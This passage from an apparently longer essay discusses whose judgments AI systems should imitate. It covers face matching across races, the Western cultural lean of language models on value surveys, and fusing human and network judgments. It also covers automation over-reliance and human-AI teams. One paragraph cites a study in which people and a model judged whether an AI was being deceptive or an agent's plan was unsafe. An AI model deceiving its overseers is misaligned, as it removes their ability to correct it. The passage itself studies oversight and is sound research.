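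The average lay person may therefore be an acceptable target for judging faces, but a developer should not assume that this holds for other subjects. Even for faces, a personal model predicts someone's judgments better than a model of the whole population. Using 20 judgments from a person, Higashi correctly predicted 65 percent of that person's choices of the odd one out among three faces, compared with 59 percent for the population model. In further tests, a personal model predicted someone's answers better than the majority vote of about 23 other people did.

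Higashi could barely tell people's race, sex or age from their personal models. This result and the group differences that Huang and colleagues found can both be right if groups differ slightly on average and people within each group differ much more. A developer who wants to predict how alike faces look to a particular user might therefore learn more from 20 of the user's judgments than from the user's ethnicity. This would not apply to predicting how accurately a user identifies people, where the other-race effect is well established.

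### Representing the people affected

The argument from representation is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so a machine that makes such decisions should judge as they do. The argument assumes that the machine reflects the people affected and not just those who were easiest to sample. It also assumes that people's judgments express their interests, and that copying the judgments is a good way to serve those interests.

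Language models can easily reflect the wrong people. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and trust. They collected 1,000 responses to each question and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and among the farthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT resembled its people, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations.

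The same pattern appeared in a test of thinking style. A person given the words "shampoo," "hair" and "beard" can pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. People in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies choose the category more often. GPT's answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When Atari and colleagues asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", GPT mostly gave personal traits. People in WEIRD societies tend to do the same, while people elsewhere more often mention family and social roles.

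Later tests mostly confirm the Western lean but make it harder to locate a model's values precisely. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared 12 models with survey data from 88 countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on a map of cultural values, and all ten landed in the half associated with self-expression. But a friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by as much as 2.4 units on this map, comparable to the distance between countries.

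In 42 percent of combinations of model and question, answers varied more with wording and chance than between models. These answers may still be meaningful. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer to a question, even a small amount of noise would exceed the variation between models.

The lean varies by country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three newer models on personal dilemmas in ten countries. Their advice was generally more individualist than the survey answers from those countries, especially for Nigeria. For Japan it was less individualist, which the study attributes to traditional stereotypes.

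Models also make people within a country look too similar. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" gave answers that resembled those of Catholic Europe and varied less than real people's. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that simulated respondents kept 70 to 87 percent of the real spread of answers for WEIRD countries, but only 11 to 60 percent for others. These figures come from a model with 70 billion parameters, and the training meant to align it with people had widened the gap. A smaller family of models showed little difference. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, find that models also underestimate differences between societies. A developer who wants to represent Ethiopians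 therefore can't safely replace answers from many Ethiopians with a model's guess at a typical one.

### Whether representation requires imitation

The main objection to this argument is that a machine can serve people's interests without copying their perceptual errors, and even a perfect sample would not answer this objection. A traveler at a passport gate wants the gate to recognize her. If most travelers are poor at matching faces of other races, a gate that copied their judgments would wrongly stop some travelers, and hardly anyone would feel represented by those mistakes.

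Travelers could instead have a say in how the gate treats errors. As the earlier passport example showed, the best choice of model depends on how bad each kind of error is. No one can judge that from skill at matching faces alone, and travelers have a direct stake in the answer. A developer could ask travelers to weigh the errors, set the match threshold accordingly, and still train the system on known identities.

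The best reply to the objection is that people's interests sometimes depend on what they or others perceive. The woman with the disguised photograph wants her neighbors not to recognize her, regardless of an identity network's output. A family having a damaged portrait restored may care more about whether the face looks right to them than about a network's measurements. Correcting the viewers' impressions in these cases would be a mistake, because those impressions determine whether the filter or the restoration has worked.

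This reply is convincing for privacy filters and portraits, but it doesn't extend to passport gates or courts. It also turns an argument about representation into one about prediction. The filter has to predict what the neighbors will see, but it does so in the woman's interests, even though the neighbors might prefer to recognize her.

Moral judgments are harder to sort into errors and interests because there is no answer key, so a developer can't dismiss a common moral judgment as a mistake the way they can dismiss a false match. But people's first answers are not always a good guide to their values. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the order of the scenarios influenced both lay people's and philosophers' verdicts. A developer could show the same people the scenarios in several orders and use only the judgments that stay the same. If people still disagree, averaging their answers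 could misrepresent a minority, as it did with art, and that minority may be the people whom the decision affects most.

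## Combining people and machines that judge differently

The arguments for imitating experts and for imitating lay people both assume that a machine should judge like some group of people. Another view is that it should judge differently from all of them, so that people and machines can correct each other's mistakes. For face matching, there is good evidence for this view when a fixed rule combines the judgments, but the results are worse when a person sees the machine's answer before making the final decision.

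### How differently networks and people see faces

Networks can match faces about as accurately as experts while ranking pairs of faces differently than people do. In the forensic proficiency test, Towler and colleagues correlated the ratings of 177 participants with the scores of ten networks. The average correlation was 0.27 for same-person pairs and −0.19 for different-person pairs, so pairs of strangers that people rated as less alike tended to get higher similarity scores from the networks. The researchers suggest that human face perception evolved for other purposes, such as recognizing acquaintances and reading expressions, while engineers build networks only to match identities.

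The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from seven pairs of strangers, and adding more people or networks would not make those pairs more representative. Selecting difficult pairs could also have produced the correlation. If a test includes strangers because they look alike to either people or software, the pairs that people can tell apart will tend to be the ones that the software confuses.

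*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 33 pairs of strangers, each given a high similarity score by at least one of four commercial algorithms. Untrained reviewers were more likely to mistake the strangers for one person when the algorithm's score was in a higher range. If the negative correlation held generally, those pairs should have been the easiest to tell apart. People and networks probably tend to agree about which strangers look alike, with many exceptions.

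*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) examines which training tasks lead a neural network to judge similarity as people do. The researchers trained six networks of the same design. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and one from computer-generated faces. Two learned to compress and reconstruct images, again with one on each kind of face. The fifth learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, pose and lighting from which a computer had drawn a face. The sixth learned to sort ordinary photographs into object categories. The researchers then asked 864 people to arrange pairs of artificial faces, six pairs at a time, by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

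All six networks predicted people's rankings about equally well when the faces were chosen at random and seen from the front. Faces that differ in shape often differ in color and texture too, so very different methods can produce the same order. The researchers therefore also designed pairs on which the networks disagreed. The network trained to identify people from photographs, the inverse-rendering network and the object network did best across all the tests. None came close to the best score possible given how much people disagree with each other.

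Training a network on identity therefore doesn't make it especially unlike people, but a large gap between them remains. The identity network trained on photographs was the best predictor for realistic faces, while inverse rendering was among the best for simpler computer-drawn faces. All six networks used an older design, so the study can't show how closely current commercial systems match human perception.

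### What fusion adds

Fusion means combining independent judgments, usually by averaging ratings. A network's scores must first be put on the same scale as people's ratings. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used this formula:

ŝ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the network's score for a pair, s_min and s_max are its lowest and highest scores on the test, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. Suppose a network's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 and people's ratings run from −3 to +3. A score of 0.6 becomes +1 on the human scale. If a person rates the same pair −2, the fused rating is −0.5, which leans slightly towards "different people".

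Towler and colleagues used their test results to simulate teams of two or three experts, two or three networks, or a mixture. Mixed teams almost always did better than teams of only people or only networks, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. Averaging the answers of two or three experts who had worked alone was about as accurate as the forensic laboratories' joint answers, so pooling may explain much of the laboratories' lead.

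Adding one network to another helped less, probably because most networks have similar designs and learn from similar photographs. ArcFace, which had relatively different scores from the other networks, gained the most from being combined with them. The researchers recommend that developers "deliberately engineer diversity" instead of making people and machines process faces alike. For police searches, they suggest having super-recognizers screen the software's results, examiners review the likely matches, and then a second network check the examiners' conclusions.

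The exact scores are probably too optimistic. The researchers picked the best networks, and the ones that combined best with them, from results on the same 20 pairs they used to score the teams. They report that almost all the networks gave similar results, but say that researchers should test such teams on new faces.

### How close the partners must be

Averaging two judges can also give a less accurate result than using the better one alone. Phillips and colleagues studied when this happens, using ratings of 84 pairs of faces from 73 people, including examiners and students. They combined each person's ratings with the scores of a network that had an AUC of 0.947, then compared the team with its more accurate member. The gain shrank as the gap in accuracy between the person and the network grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Pairs of people showed the same pattern, with a correlation of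 −0.74. The researchers' "proximal accuracy rule" is to combine two judges only if they are about equally accurate.

A person can be clearly worse than the machine and still improve its results. The best cut-off was an AUC gap of 0.092, so a person with an AUC of 0.855 could help the network. Most people who were further behind made it worse. On a second test, with 20 pairs, 184 people and a different network, the cut-off was 0.188. The table shows the average AUC for several ways of organizing the work.

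| Who decides | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Network fused with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Network fused only with people within the cut-off, otherwise alone | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in random pairs | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| People in the best possible pairs | 0.973 | 0.961 |

On the second test, fusing the network with everyone was worse on average than using the network alone, but choosing the partners fixed this. However, the researchers used the answers to the same tests to set the cut-offs and choose the best human pairs, so an employer should expect smaller gains on new faces. The cut-off also doubled from one test to the other, so 0.092 won't suit every test.

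A standard model from signal detection theory helps explain the rule and shows what it leaves out. Suppose two judges' ratings contain random errors of the same size, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. If the judges' sensitivities are d′₁ and d′₂, averaging their ratings gives

d′(team) = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

If a machine has a sensitivity of 2, a person has a sensitivity of 1, and their errors are independent, the team has a sensitivity of 2.12, slightly better than the machine alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the team's sensitivity is 1.73, worse than the machine alone. When both partners have a sensitivity of 2, the team's sensitivity is 2.83 with independent errors, 2.31 with a correlation of 0.5, and 2 if they make exactly the same errors.

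In this model, the first test's cut-off fits a correlation of about 0.4 between the people's errors and the network's, while the second's fits a correlation close to zero. These estimates are rough because real errors differ in size, but they suggest one reason the cut-offs differed.

This is a reason not to train a machine to imitate the people it will work with. A perfect copy of an examiner would be as accurate as the examiner but useless as a second opinion on that examiner's cases. A machine trained on known identities instead can be just as accurate and is more likely to catch the examiner's mistakes.

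### Agreeing with a person or correcting them

Often a person sees the machine's answer before making the final decision, rather than the two judgments being averaged. The machine can then help only if the person takes its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) argues that the qualities that make people trust a machine can conflict with those that make it useful.

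The argument starts from a simple model in which people keep their own answer when they feel confident. When they are unsure, they follow the machine with probability r, the share of confident cases on which the machine agrees with them. So the more often a machine contradicts people when they feel confident, the less often they follow it when they need help.

In a hypothetical example, a person is confident about half the cases and right on 80 percent of those. The person alone would be right on 50 percent of the rest.

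| Machine | Agreement on confident cases | Right on unsure cases | Team right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| Corrective | 40% | 90% | 73% |
| Compromise | 70% | 75% | 74% |
| Two specialized models | 95% | 90% | 84% |

With the compromise machine, the person follows the advice on 70 percent of the unsure cases, so the team gets 67.5 percent of them right (0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.50).

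Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost of making a single model more agreeable. Let T be the increase in its error on unsure cases for each small unit by which its disagreement on confident cases falls. Then

T ≥ λ / (2α − 1) × (d_c / d_a) × (−cos φ)

Here α is the person's accuracy on confident cases, and d_a and d_c are the distances from the model's settings to the best settings for agreeing and for correcting, respectively. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two errors rise fastest, and λ compares how sharply the errors curve. If the two goals still conflict as the model approaches the best settings for agreement, the penalty grows without limit as d_a shrinks towards zero.

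We can picture each error as a valley, with the best settings at the bottom. The ground is almost flat near the bottom of the agreement valley, so another step towards the lowest point gains very little agreement. But that point is partway up the side of the accuracy valley, where the same step still noticeably reduces accuracy.

The proof assumes questions with two possible answers and a logistic regression, a simple model that applies the same weights to every case. It also assumes that, once the correct answer is known, the person's mistakes don't help predict the machine's. If improving one goal doesn't harm the other, −cos φ is zero or negative and the bound sets no limit.

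The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a single model that does both jobs. A more flexible network might learn which cases people feel sure about, match their answers on those, and aim for accuracy on the rest. Amin and colleagues achieve something similar with two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers on cases they feel confident about, and the other learns the correct answers on cases they feel unsure about. For each new case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need information about how sure the person feels.

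They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognize, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. Simulated people, based on real answers to 500 images, were right 65 percent of the time alone, 75 percent with the two models, 71 percent with the best single model and 69 percent with an ordinary one. But the two-model system was right 83 percent of the time by itself, so adding the simulated people made it less accurate. The researchers had stopped training the models early, when they were about as accurate as people, to leave room for people to contribute.

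The approach is risky for face matching because a machine that learns to agree with people when they are confident will also agree when they are confident but wrong. For example, it would support super-recognizers' confident false matches, and a court might treat its agreement as independent evidence.

### People who check a machine

An accurate machine may help little if people distrust or overrule it because they can't follow its judgments. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, had 160 people match faces alone and then with answers from a simulated system that was 95 percent accurate. Most people improved, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone. In earlier experiments, two of the researchers had found that people overturned the system's correct answers and missed its errors.

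People who trusted automation more than their own ability gained more from the system. In a reanalysis of the earlier experiments, participants who said they would prefer a computer partner improved by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 5.6 points for those who preferred a human. Participants answered this question only after the task, so some may have preferred the computer because it had helped them.

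People follow machines too readily, and more trust would make this problem worse, so the case these results make for machines that judge as people do is weaker than it might seem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants followed a fictitious algorithm's answers even when the instructions told them to ignore those answers.

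Making the source more human may not change how much it influences people either. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces already labeled "same" or "different". The labels shifted volunteers' ratings but didn't affect how well they could tell the faces apart. Volunteers said they distrusted human identifications more than a computer's, but labels from both influenced them equally.

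Letting people think first is another possible remedy. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared advice shown with the faces to advice that people had to request. The AI was right on 92.5 percent of pairs. In the first experiment, 80 participants requested advice on about 27 percent of the trials where it was optional, and their overall accuracy was no better than when the advice was always shown. By not asking, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice.

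Fusion avoids these problems because it records both judgments separately and combines them with a rule. But the person no longer makes the final decision, and the law or the public may demand that a person does. An agency could compromise by recording the reviewer's rating before revealing the machine's score and sending serious disagreements to a forensic examiner.

In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, independent reviewers caught most of the algorithms' false matches. The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces and did not see the algorithms' decisions. They mistook about 9 percent of the false matches for genuine ones at the loosest of three security settings and 21 percent at the strictest. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the strangers it still matches also look more alike to people.

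Reviewers also rejected or were unsure about a third of the genuine matches. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 10 are false. At these rates, reviewers would catch about 8 of the false matches but fail to confirm about 327 of the 990 genuine ones. Real results should be better, because the researchers chose genuine pairs that the algorithms had scored relatively low. Three quarters of the pairs in the test also showed two different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different". Even so, a review process that catches most false matches may be impractical at a busy border.

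At the strictest setting, the reviewers' error rate varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes. The advice is sensible, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs of strangers at each setting, so a few unusually similar strangers could account for the differences in error rate.

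Similar problems appear outside face matching. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about overseeing AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3 percent. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew which to believe would be right on 78.0 percent.

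That figure is an upper limit, and a realistic target would be lower. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on about half of the questions the model gets wrong, but nobody could tell when to use the coin's answer instead of the model's. The researchers had also chosen questions that were difficult for models. The correlations between errors are better evidence of useful differences: they were 0.41 between people and a model, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

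None of the methods Shi and colleagues tested reliably turned these differences into higher accuracy. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Giving people only parts of a task to answer or check, with Gemini, caused a similar fall. The researchers also tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing confidence. Even with the best rule for each set-up, the result averaged 0.3 points below using the better source alone.

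This agrees with Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, as summarized in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). People with AI help often did better than people alone, but on average they did not do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Different errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a team to beat both of its members.

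### Choosing partners and weights

Combining a face matching network's judgments with people's removes the need to decide whom the network should imitate, because the network can learn from known identities. Someone still has to choose the people and decide how much weight to give each judgment.

A weak partner can do harm because everyone gets equal weight, but the weights don't have to be equal. If two judges' errors are independent and equally large, the best weights are proportional to their sensitivities, and the team's sensitivity becomes √(d′₁² + d′₂²). For a machine with a sensitivity of 2 and a person with a sensitivity of 0.5, a plain average gives 1.77, while the best weights give 2.06, so the person adds very little but no longer lowers the team's accuracy. Setting the weights requires a test with known answers, as the proximal accuracy rule does.

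The right weights can also differ between populations. Suppose a machine has an AUC of 0.95 on both white and Asian faces, and a white partner has 0.90 on white faces but 0.80 on Asian ones. With a cut-off of 0.092, the partner should help only with the white faces. An operator who tested the partner only on white faces might use the same average for everyone and worsen the results for Asian people. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a team's overall gain can hide such failures.

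Averaging can also hide an examiner's caution. If an examiner gives a blurred photograph a 0, meaning inconclusive, and a network's score converts to +3, the average of +1.5 looks like moderate support for a match. Yet the examiner may have seen that the photograph couldn't support any conclusion. A court would therefore need to see both judgments, or there would need to be a rule that lets the examiner's "inconclusive" stop the case.

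For moral questions, choosing whose judgments to combine and how to weight them also means choosing whose judgments the AI should match. No test can show whose judgment should count for more, just as no test can when two ethicists disagree. A developer could have the machine report how people's judgments divide instead of averaging them, so that those responsible for the decision can see the disagreement.
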